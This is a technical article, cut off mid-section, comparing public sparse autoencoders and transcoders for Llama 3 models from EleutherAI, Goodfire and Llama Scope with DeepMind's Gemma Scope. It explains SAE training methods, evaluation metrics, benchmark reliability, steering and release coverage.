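# Public sparse autoencoders for Llama models compared with Gemma Scope

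## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and how they are measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part corresponds to a latent, one hidden unit of the SAE, which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or Korean text. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates one component of the model. Both are expensive to train for large models, so several groups have published theirs. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite (a set covering many layers of one model) for its Gemma 2 models, in mid-2024. EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), Goodfire (an interpretability company), OpenMOSS (a research group at Fudan University) and Meta's FAIR laboratory have released SAEs or transcoders for models of the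 Llama 3 series. Finding out whether researchers then moved to Gemma 2, and whether the quality of the releases had anything to do with it, requires evidence and some knowledge of what these networks do and how people score them.

Anyone can download the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 language models. Meta (2024) introduced Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), dated July 23, accompanied Llama 3.1, which added a 405B model. Llama 3.2 followed in September 2024, with 1B and 3B text models and two larger models that also take images as input. Llama 3.3, a single 70B model, came out in December. Google released Gemma 2 at 9B and 27B in June 2024 and at 2B at the end of July. Most of these models have a base version, which is only pretrained, and an instruct version, which is trained further to follow instructions.

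### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

All these models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, its activation vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Researchers usually collect activations at three sites in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

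Most neurons in an MLP do not stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons.

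*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can arise in a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because these directions overlap, one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours, but features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Interference is much easier to limit in high dimensions, because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far results from such small networks carry over to real ones.

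If they carry over, an activation vector is approximately a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. Finding that set from examples is an old problem called dictionary learning, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used SAEs to solve it for language models. Stronger algorithms exist, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE because it scales to billions of examples and is only about as powerful as an MLP layer. A stronger method might find directions that the model itself cannot access.

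### From activation vector to latents and back

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries and computes $M$ latent values:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a template. The better $\mathbf{x}$ matches it, the higher that latent scores, and the activation function $\sigma$ then sets nearly all the scores to zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector from whatever is left:

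$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes, and the columns together form the dictionary. $M$ is the SAE's width, and $M/n$ is its expansion factor. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$ and uses no human labels. Training must also enforce sparsity, because a hidden layer wider than its input could otherwise copy the input and reveal nothing. Three methods of doing this are common.

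The original method, **ReLU with an L1 penalty**, sets negative scores to zero (ReLU) and adds $\lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$, a multiple of the summed latent values, to the loss. This penalty grows with the size of the active latents as well as their number, so the SAE learns latent values that are too small, which harms reconstruction. Researchers also have to tune $\lambda$ by trial and error to reach the sparsity they want.

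*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the $K$ highest scores for each token and zeroes the rest. $K$ sets the sparsity directly, so TopK needs no sparsity penalty and avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. A variant, BatchTopK, keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so the number kept per token is $K$ only on average.

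**JumpReLU.** In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) gave each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$. Scores below $\theta$ become zero, and scores above it pass unchanged. The penalty is $\lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_0$, which counts active latents regardless of their size. Gradient descent can't minimize this count directly, because a tiny change in $\theta$ usually doesn't change which latents are active. But the *expected* loss varies smoothly with $\theta$, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated its slope from the scores close to the threshold.

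Suppose four latents score 5.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.8 on a token. ReLU keeps the first three, including the 0.3, which is probably noise. TopK with $K=2$ keeps only 5.0 and 1.2, as does JumpReLU with thresholds of 1. If the scores on another token are 5, 4, 3 and 0, TopK still keeps two latents but JumpReLU keeps three, so JumpReLU can use more latents on a complicated token. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU's reconstructions matched or slightly beat TopK's at equal sparsity. DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, and OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope with TopK.

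Large SAEs also develop dead latents, which stop activating altogether and waste compute. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With a different initialisation and an extra loss term, only 7% died in an SAE with 16 million latents.

### Transcoders

An SAE on an MLP's output receives that output and rebuilds it. A transcoder receives the MLP's *input* and predicts its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used the same encoder and decoder as a ReLU SAE and changed only the target:

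$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The SAE shows which pieces the output contains, while the transcoder is a sparse approximation of the computation that produced them, so it is useful for tracing how one latent drives another. An earlier latent's direct contribution to a later one is its activation times the dot product of its decoder column and the later latent's encoder row. This dot product is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret some latents from the weights alone. The tokens that most activated one of them were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, which are endings of European surnames. Attribution graphs, which map how latents influence each other on a given prompt, build on the fixed dot product.

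Two extensions matter for the Llama and Gemma releases. A cross-layer transcoder has latents that can write to the outputs of several later MLPs. A skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

The extra path handles the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares skip transcoders with SAEs of equal width and sparsity on one model from each family. On Llama 3.2 1B, switching from the SAE to the skip transcoder raised the accuracy of text labels in one test from 77.2% to 85.7% and reduced the increase in the model's prediction loss from 1.5% to 1.0%. On Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 84.6% and the loss increase fell from 1.6% to 0.53%.

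It is a little surprising that transcoders score better than SAEs, since a transcoder has the harder task of predicting an output it isn't given. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this in a model whose MLP outputs are, by design, sparse sums over a fixed dictionary. An SAE of the right width could have represented that dictionary exactly, but the transcoder still scored better on every metric, at both sparsity levels and with both alternative sparsity methods tried. One practical advantage of SAEs is that researchers can train them directly on the residual stream, where there is no single component to imitate.

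### What the measures capture and what they miss

The usual measure of sparsity is **L0**, the average number of latents active on one token. SAEs with a lower L0 are easier to inspect, and papers commonly plot L0 against reconstruction error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when L0 is too low, such a plot can favour an SAE that has learned the wrong features. The paper used artificial activations generated from 50 known features, about 11 of them active at a time. An SAE trained with L0 restricted to 5 reached a squared error of 2.73 by blending features that tend to occur together, while an SAE built from the true features scored 4.88 under the same restriction. Gao and colleagues described the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct every vector perfectly by memorising it.

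For reconstruction, the simplest measure is the **fraction of variance unexplained** (FVU), the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average vector:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|_2^2}$$

**Explained variance** is 1 − FVU. Both measures treat errors of the same size alike, whether or not the model uses the lost information. A good score also doesn't mean that the SAE found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs (which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered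 features were common ones. This is weak evidence in favour of TopK, and so of Llama Scope's method over Gemma Scope's, because results on artificial data of this kind may not hold for real models.

**Delta loss** is the rise in a model's cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token, when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activations. A perfect SAE scores zero. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports consistently higher delta loss on the residual stream than at the MLP and attention sites, although FVU was about the same. The paper attributes this to the fact that everything later layers receive from earlier ones passes through the residual stream, whereas one MLP or attention block supplies a small fraction of it. Delta loss is therefore a poor way to compare SAEs trained at different sites. It also depends on the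 model and the test text, so equal values for a Llama SAE and a Gemma SAE need not mean equal quality.

Many papers convert it into **loss recovered**,

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the SAE in place and $H_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero. If these were 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the SAE would recover 98%. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks a model so thoroughly that almost anything looks good beside it. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% on GPT-4, yet the model's predictions with the SAE in place were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

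These numbers don't measure whether a person can understand the latents, so researchers use a second language model to assess that. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which an explainer model reads 40 short passages that activate a latent and writes a label for it. A scorer model then uses the label to predict which unseen passages activate the latent ("detection") or which marked words do ("fuzzing"). The scorer's accuracy is the latent's score. Writing the labels costs about $200 per million latents.

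High label scores do not require a trained model or a fully trained SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the label scores were close to those for the real models. But latents in the trained models became less token-specific in later layers, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using SAEs with some weights held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

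Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) responded to such doubts with *SAEBench*, a benchmark of eight measures, several of them tied to tasks. They regard the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient evidence of quality. The benchmark has its own problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds and worked out how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be meaningful.

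| Measure | What it tests | Mean score | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | How well the most relevant latent classifies text by a known concept (5 datasets) | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | A variant of sparse probing with 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | Whether edits to latents change one fact about an entity and spare the others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
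| Automated interpretability | How well text labels predict activation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Whether deleting latents rids a biased classifier of an unwanted cue | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Whether deleting latents harms only the intended classifier | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the last measure, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is almost as large as the score itself. With 500 latents deleted, scores on both deletion tests also got worse as SAEs trained for longer, and Chanin advises against using either test. Even the better measures did not reliably separate close variants of one design. A difference of a point or two between a Llama suite and a Gemma suite is weak evidence that one suite is better, especially since the underlying models differ.

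### The size of a single SAE

An SAE with an expansion factor of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 latents, because the model's activation vector has 4,096 entries. The encoder and decoder each hold 131,072 × 4,096 weights, about 1.07 billion together. At 32-bit precision (four bytes per weight), these weights take up 4.3 GB for one site in one layer. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, roughly quadruples the memory, because each weight also needs a gradient and two running averages.

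A university group can train one SAE of this size. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours each, on a single Nvidia A100 processor. A full suite needs far more compute. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) counts 128 positions in Llama 3.1 8B: three sites and a transcoder in each of 32 layers. Covering them all at an expansion factor of 32 takes about 137 billion weights, many times more than the model has. DeepMind trained most Gemma Scope SAEs on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Korznikov and colleagues used. If training time scaled in proportion, 128 such runs would occupy one A100 for nearly three years. That estimate covers only one width and one sparsity level, and doesn't include failed runs.

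Training SAEs can also require a lot of storage. Groups that train several SAEs on the same activations prefer to save the activations to disk, because rerunning the language model for each SAE takes more compute. Lieberum and colleagues put the requirement at about 100 TiB for one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Before Gemma Scope, most work with SAEs on modern models used only the residual stream at a single layer.

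## Partial releases for Llama: EleutherAI and Goodfire

EleutherAI published SAEs for Llama 3 before Gemma Scope existed. Its largest set with a public record of progress, however, consists mostly of early checkpoints. Goodfire released one SAE each for two instruct models and ran an online service that used them, which it has since shut down. Both groups share their files on Hugging Face, a website for publishing models and datasets. Each repository has a model card (a short description of its contents), a file listing and a dated history of changes, so anyone can compare what a group announced with what it uploaded.

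### EleutherAI's four repositories

The oldest repository, EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, holds SAEs for the residual stream of the base Llama 3 8B model. Hugging Face lists its last update as July 9, 2024, about three weeks before Gemma Scope's release. The "32x" is the expansion factor, so each SAE has 131,072 latents. EleutherAI trained the SAEs on a sample of RedPajama, an open collection of mostly web text, and released them under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The file for layer 28 is 2.15 GB, half the size of an SAE this wide at 32-bit precision, so EleutherAI probably stored the weights at 16 bits.

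The SAEs came with a training library that supported only TopK, because EleutherAI considered it an improvement on the L1 penalty with no drawbacks. The library recomputes the language model's activations during training instead of saving them to disk. This requires more compute but spares small groups the storage.

Three days after that last update, EleutherAI started a second version, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024), which was changed six times between July 12 and July 16 and not since. EleutherAI planned to train on about 8.5 billion tokens from RedPajama v2, slightly more than DeepMind used for most Gemma Scope SAEs, but only one SAE got that far. Nora Belrose, who made all the uploads, added it on July 16. It covers the 25th layer, labelled layer 24 because the numbering starts at zero. EleutherAI described the others on the model card as early checkpoints of a continuing run, last uploaded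 at 7,000 steps, and promised updates.

EleutherAI had not updated the release by May 2025, when its file listing had the same contents as in July 2024: an SAE for the token embeddings, one for each odd-numbered layer from 1 to 29, and one for layer 24. Of these 17 SAEs, 16 are unfinished. An early checkpoint can still be useful for looking at individual latents, but it is a poor basis for comparing layers. If the SAE at layer 23 looks worse than the one at layer 24, the cause could be a real difference between the layers or just the shorter training.

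EleutherAI moved to Llama 3.1 soon after Meta released it in July 2024, but covered much less of the model. The repository *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* contains two SAEs, for the MLP outputs at layers 23 and 29. EleutherAI set $K$ to 128 in the configuration file for layer 29, so 128 of the 131,072 latents are active on each token. EleutherAI again trained on 8.5 billion tokens of RedPajama v2. The model card includes this information and a code example, but no measure of quality and no warning that 30 of the 32 layers are missing, which readers can learn only from the file listing.

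The last of the four, EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, doubles the width to 262,144 latents and adds the residual stream at the same two layers, for a total of four SAEs. Its upload dates suggest it was released around September 2024. The July 2024 date on the *Llama3.1-8B* page of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of public SAEs, is more likely to be the language model's, because the page gives the same date for Llama Scope, whose paper came out three months later.

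Researchers could use these repositories to study single latents in the second half of Llama 3.1 8B, or to do rougher work across half the layers of Llama 3 8B. They couldn't trace a computation through Llama 3.1 from layer to layer. The file histories don't show why EleutherAI stopped. It did keep working on sparse networks for Llama, and later released transcoders.

### Changing the sparsity after training

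The 64x set differs from the earlier ones in both width and training loss. EleutherAI trained it with MultiTopK, which Gao and colleagues designed to fix a weakness in TopK.

Gao and colleagues found that using more latents per token than a TopK SAE was trained with improves reconstruction only when $K$ is slightly above its training value. Raising $K$ further makes reconstruction substantially worse. A likely reason is that the extra latents were not trained to be useful on that token. If an SAE is trained with $K=32$, latents ranked 33rd or lower on a token play no part in its reconstruction during training, so adding them back later mostly adds noise.

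MultiTopK calculates the reconstruction error at several values of $K$ and adds the results. The example Gao and colleagues give is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(K) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4K)$$

With $K=32$, the SAE has to reconstruct each vector from its 32 strongest latents and also from its 128 strongest, with the second error weighted one-eighth as much. This made the reconstruction improve steadily as more latents were included, though at $K=32$ it was slightly worse than with ordinary TopK.

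Users can also replace TopK with a fixed threshold after training, as in JumpReLU, so that the number of active latents varies from token to token. In Gao and colleagues' tests, MultiTopK SAEs reconstructed almost equally well with TopK or a threshold. Ordinary TopK SAEs did worse with a threshold once the average number of active latents exceeded the number used in training.

One MultiTopK SAE can therefore be used at several sparsity levels. A researcher can look at the 20 strongest latents to get an idea of what a token represents, then allow a few hundred when the SAE has to replace the model's real activations. Without MultiTopK, this takes a separate SAE for each sparsity level, and latent 500 in one SAE has no particular connection to latent 500 in another. It is less certain how well MultiTopK works on Llama, because Gao and colleagues tested the loss on OpenAI's models and EleutherAI's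 model card has no measurements for the Llama version.

The measurements may be missing simply because EleutherAI had not yet added the evaluation to its library. The package page, EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, still had a to-do item for measuring how far the language model's predictions shift when an SAE replaces its activations. EleutherAI has renamed the library, but the model cards for the Llama sets still use the old name in their code examples, which is a small obstacle for newcomers.

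In July 2026, visitors could browse the 64x set's layer 29 residual-stream latents on Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* page without installing anything. On the 2025 version of the release page, Neuronpedia had not enabled inference, so visitors could read stored examples but not test a latent on their own text.

### Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3 8B Instruct

Goodfire wanted to change a chatbot's behaviour, whereas EleutherAI's sets were general-purpose. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, dated September 25, 2024, introduced a chat interface in which users could turn latents up or down and watch the answers change. The interface used a single SAE on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3 8B Instruct.

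Changing behaviour in this way is called steering. An SAE never reconstructs an activation vector perfectly, so Goodfire kept the error and added it back:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\tilde{\mathbf{z}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the SAE's reconstruction error, $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ holds the latent values after the user's edits, and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ goes back into the model. If the user edits nothing, $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ equals $\mathbf{x}$ and the model behaves normally. Reconstruction errors therefore matter less for steering than for delta loss, which counts every error that damages the predictions. An SAE with a mediocre delta loss could still work well for steering if the directions it has learned are good.

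The SAE used ReLU with an L1 penalty, which was already dated. Goodfire acknowledged that TopK and JumpReLU scored better on some measures, but worried that both seemed to produce some latents that fire on a very large share of tokens. Such latents are hard to label and use. Investigating this properly would have delayed the product, so the team chose the simpler method and left the comparison for later. That was a sensible engineering decision, but it isn't evidence that ReLU SAEs steer better, because Goodfire didn't report a direct comparison.

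The L1 penalty didn't discourage near-duplicate latents, which Goodfire called echoes, because two latents at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. Editing one latent was usually enough to strengthen a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often meant pushing several latents negative, possibly because the remaining copies stayed active or because later layers compensated for the suppressed one.

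### Why chat data worked better for steering

Goodfire collected its activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million real conversations with chatbots. The most relevant finding for other Llama releases is that using web text (the FineWeb dataset) or a model without chat training also produced interesting latents, but they transferred less well to chat.

Goodfire's explanation is that web text lacks the special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends in a chat model's input. The team conjectured that many of the latents that matter most for behaviour are active on these tokens, including ones that determine the style of the coming reply. An SAE trained on web text has no examples of these tokens, so it can't learn those latents.

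Goodfire also tried training SAEs on a mix of web text and several sources of chat and instruction data. These SAEs learned a more diverse set of latents, but far more of them were dead or very rarely active. Many latents were easy to interpret but still made poor targets for steering. The team suggested that latents become interpretable before they become good enough to steer with, and that a more varied dataset of the same size gives each latent fewer examples to learn from. If that is right, EleutherAI's early checkpoints may be interpretable but not trained enough for steering.

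Goodfire's steering comparison is limited evidence, because Goodfire described it as a qualitative impression and it involved one layer of one model. The result on mixed data also depends on the training budget, and Goodfire expected mixtures to do better with more training. The case against using web text alone for a chat model is stronger, because there is a plausible mechanism. It applies to all of EleutherAI's sets, which pair base models with web text, and to Llama Scope, the first full suite for a Llama model, which He and colleagues trained on the SlimPajama text corpus. Training on web text is not a defect for studying a base model, but it makes these sets a doubtful choice for controlling an instruct model.

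The special tokens also caused problems for automatic labelling. Goodfire had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read examples of each latent and describe what they had in common. For the most influential latents, the examples were often special tokens or punctuation marks, so Claude described the token and missed what the model was storing there. Such labels can still score highly, because a label like "fires at the start of the reply" may predict the activations perfectly without explaining what the latent does.

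### Open weights for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B

The September release was an interface, and the weights of its SAE never appeared among Goodfire's public models. On December 23, 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, an online service that let programmers run Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and read or edit their latents. Goodfire promised to publish the newer SAEs behind Ember within weeks, and its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reported their release on January 10, 2025.

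Goodfire's two SAEs read the residual stream of instruct models and were trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* covers layer 19 of 32 and has an L0 of 91, while *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* covers layer 50 of 80 and has an L0 of 121. Users must accept Meta's Llama 3.1 community licence for the first and its Llama 3.3 community licence for the second, both of which impose more conditions than the MIT licence.

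Neither model card gives a width. For the 70B SAE, the file size settles it. Goodfire's file is 4.3 GB at 32-bit precision, and Llama 3.3 70B has activation vectors with 8,192 entries, so the SAE has 65,536 latents:

$$65{,}536 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ matrices} \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 4.3\text{ GB}$$

Neuronpedia has a page for latent 65,498, which is consistent with an expansion factor of 8, a quarter of the factor of 32 in EleutherAI's first set.

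That seems to have been deliberate. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, reported that in their experience, narrower and sparser SAEs than usual were better for steering. They expected text classification to favour wider SAEs, placed earlier or later in the model. A classification benchmark would therefore put Goodfire's SAEs at a disadvantage even if the team had trained them well.

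Goodfire also removed some latents before release, about 30% for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model, according to McGrath and colleagues. These figures combine dead latents with harmful ones, mostly tied to graphic descriptions of crime in the chat data, so the share removed for safety alone is unclear. The 70B file is about as large as it would be with every latent included (deleting 3.5% would shrink it to 4.1 GB), so Goodfire probably blanked the removed latents rather than deleting them from the file. Someone studying how Llama represents dangerous requests might need the missing latents, which Goodfire offered to safety researchers who asked by email.

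The evidence that these SAEs steer well is thin. Goodfire asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate steered answers from 0 to 10, for behaviours such as talking like a pirate or sounding anxious, but the announcement doesn't include the scores. A demonstration by McGrath and colleagues also shows how such ratings can mislead. They asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a pirate latent:

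| Steering strength | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| 0.6 | Full pirate style, with most facts correct apart from the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, some distances converted to nautical units |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong, but still a high rating from Claude |

Claude rated the outputs for coherence and piracy and had no instruction to check the astronomy. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged this flaw and concluded that people still needed to read the steered outputs.

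### What remained after the API closed

By February 2026 Goodfire had added a notice to its September 2024 post saying that the demo interface and API were deprecated. In September 2026 the weights for both SAEs were still available on Goodfire's Hugging Face page, unchanged since January 11, 2025. The SAE for the 8B model had 64 recent downloads and the one for the 70B model had 55. The page listed no newer SAE for any Llama model.

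The labels were more vulnerable, because both model cards sent users to Ember for them. Neuronpedia had already provided replacements for the 70B SAE. Its late-2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, announced new labels, a search for the latents active on a user's own text, and steering from November 22. The Neuronpedia page was still up in July 2026. Hosting matters a good deal for Llama 3.3 70B because its weights take up about 140 GB at 16-bit precision, and most researchers can't run it on their own machines.

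Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on one good graphics card, so losing the API did less harm there. A user without Goodfire's labels can generate new ones. At Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $200 per million latents, labelling even 131,072 latents would cost about $26. The greater loss is convenience. A newcomer who could have steered Llama with a few lines of code in 2025 has to load the SAE, connect it to the model and find useful latents first in 2026.

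### Smaller releases by other researchers

Arditi and Chen also published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while reproducing a result about latents linked to a "misaligned persona". Neuronpedia hosts them with labels, inference and steering. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) lists the set as having about 131,000 latents at each of seven layers (3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 and 27). That is much better coverage than Goodfire's single layer for an instruct model of this size.

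The training data was the kind of mixture that Goodfire had moved away from. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which reuses Arditi's recipe, gives the proportions as 64% general text from the Pile corpus, 35% LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1% data from research on emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow harmful training). The two approaches have different purposes, since a set meant for studying a model's character needs some breadth. Nobody has settled which is better for steering.

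Researchers don't have to wait for a public suite. For the 2026 paper, a team trained its own SAE for the residual stream at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens per SAE and an expansion factor of 8. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours to train an SAE on as many tokens. At that rate, all 32 would take 16 days on a single A100, which a university group could manage.

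Two other releases are more limited. Neuronpedia's *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct* page hosts an SAE by Julius Han for the residual stream at layer 25. A gated SAE computes which latents are active separately from how strongly they are active, which is another way to avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes. *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)* covers every layer of the smallest Llama instruct model, with 32,768 latents per layer and $K=32$. Its card omits the site within each layer and the training text, which would make its results hard to interpret or reproduce.

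The main EleutherAI and Goodfire releases compare as follows.

| Developer and model | Layers and sites | Width | Training data | Documentation | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, Llama 3 8B, 32x | Residual stream, including layers 10 and 28 | 131,072 | RedPajama sample | Loading example in the library's guide | MIT |
| EleutherAI, Llama 3 8B, 32x v2 | Embeddings; residual stream at odd layers 1–29 and layer 24 | 131,072 | RedPajama v2; 8.5 billion tokens for layer 24, less for the rest | Card identifies the unfinished SAEs; no quality scores | MIT |
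| EleutherAI, Llama 3.1 8B, 32x | MLP output at layers 23 and 29 | 131,072 | RedPajama v2, 8.5 billion tokens | Card with loading example; no quality scores | MIT |
| EleutherAI, Llama 3.1 8B, 64x | Residual stream and MLP output at layers 23 and 29 | 262,144 | RedPajama v2, 8.5 billion tokens | Card explains MultiTopK; no quality scores | MIT |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Residual stream at layer 19 | Not on the card | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Card with L0 and notebook; labels were on Ember | Llama 3.1 Community |
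| Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Residual stream at layer 50 | 65,536, from file size | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Card with L0 and notebook; newer labels on Neuronpedia | Llama 3.3 Community |

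## How Llama Scope and Gemma Scope were built

Neither EleutherAI nor Goodfire covered a whole Llama model. Two other groups, Google DeepMind and OpenMOSS, trained an SAE for every layer at each of the three usual sites. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on July 31, 2024. OpenMOSS introduced Llama Scope on October 29, according to the news list in its code repository, *Language Model SAEs*.

DeepMind built Gemma Scope largely for others to use. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in the announcement that they hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research", the study of how networks compute their outputs. Covering every layer matters most for circuit analysis, in which researchers trace a computation from layer to layer.

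### What each suite contains

Both groups chose widths that are powers of two. In the table below, K stands for 1,024, so 16K is 16,384 latents and 128K is 131,072. The "three sites" are the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

| Model | At every layer | At selected layers (residual stream only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B base, 26 layers | Three sites at 16K and 64K; transcoders at 16K | 32K, 128K, 256K and 512K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
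| Gemma 2 9B base, 42 layers | Three sites at 16K and 128K | 32K, 64K, 256K and 512K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B base, 46 layers | None | 128K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct, 42 layers | None | 16K and 128K at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, 32 layers | Three sites and transcoders at 32K and 128K | None |

Lieberum and colleagues report more than 400 SAEs in Gemma Scope's main release and over 2,000 in all, because DeepMind trained several SAEs with different levels of sparsity for each combination of model, layer, site and width. Llama Scope's total of 256 covers 32 layers, with four positions per layer and two widths per position. One of the four positions has transcoders instead of SAEs, so the suite contains 192 SAEs and 64 transcoders.

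Counting latents narrows the gap. Llama Scope has about 21 million:

$$32 \times 4 \times (32{,}768 + 131{,}072) = 20{,}971{,}520$$

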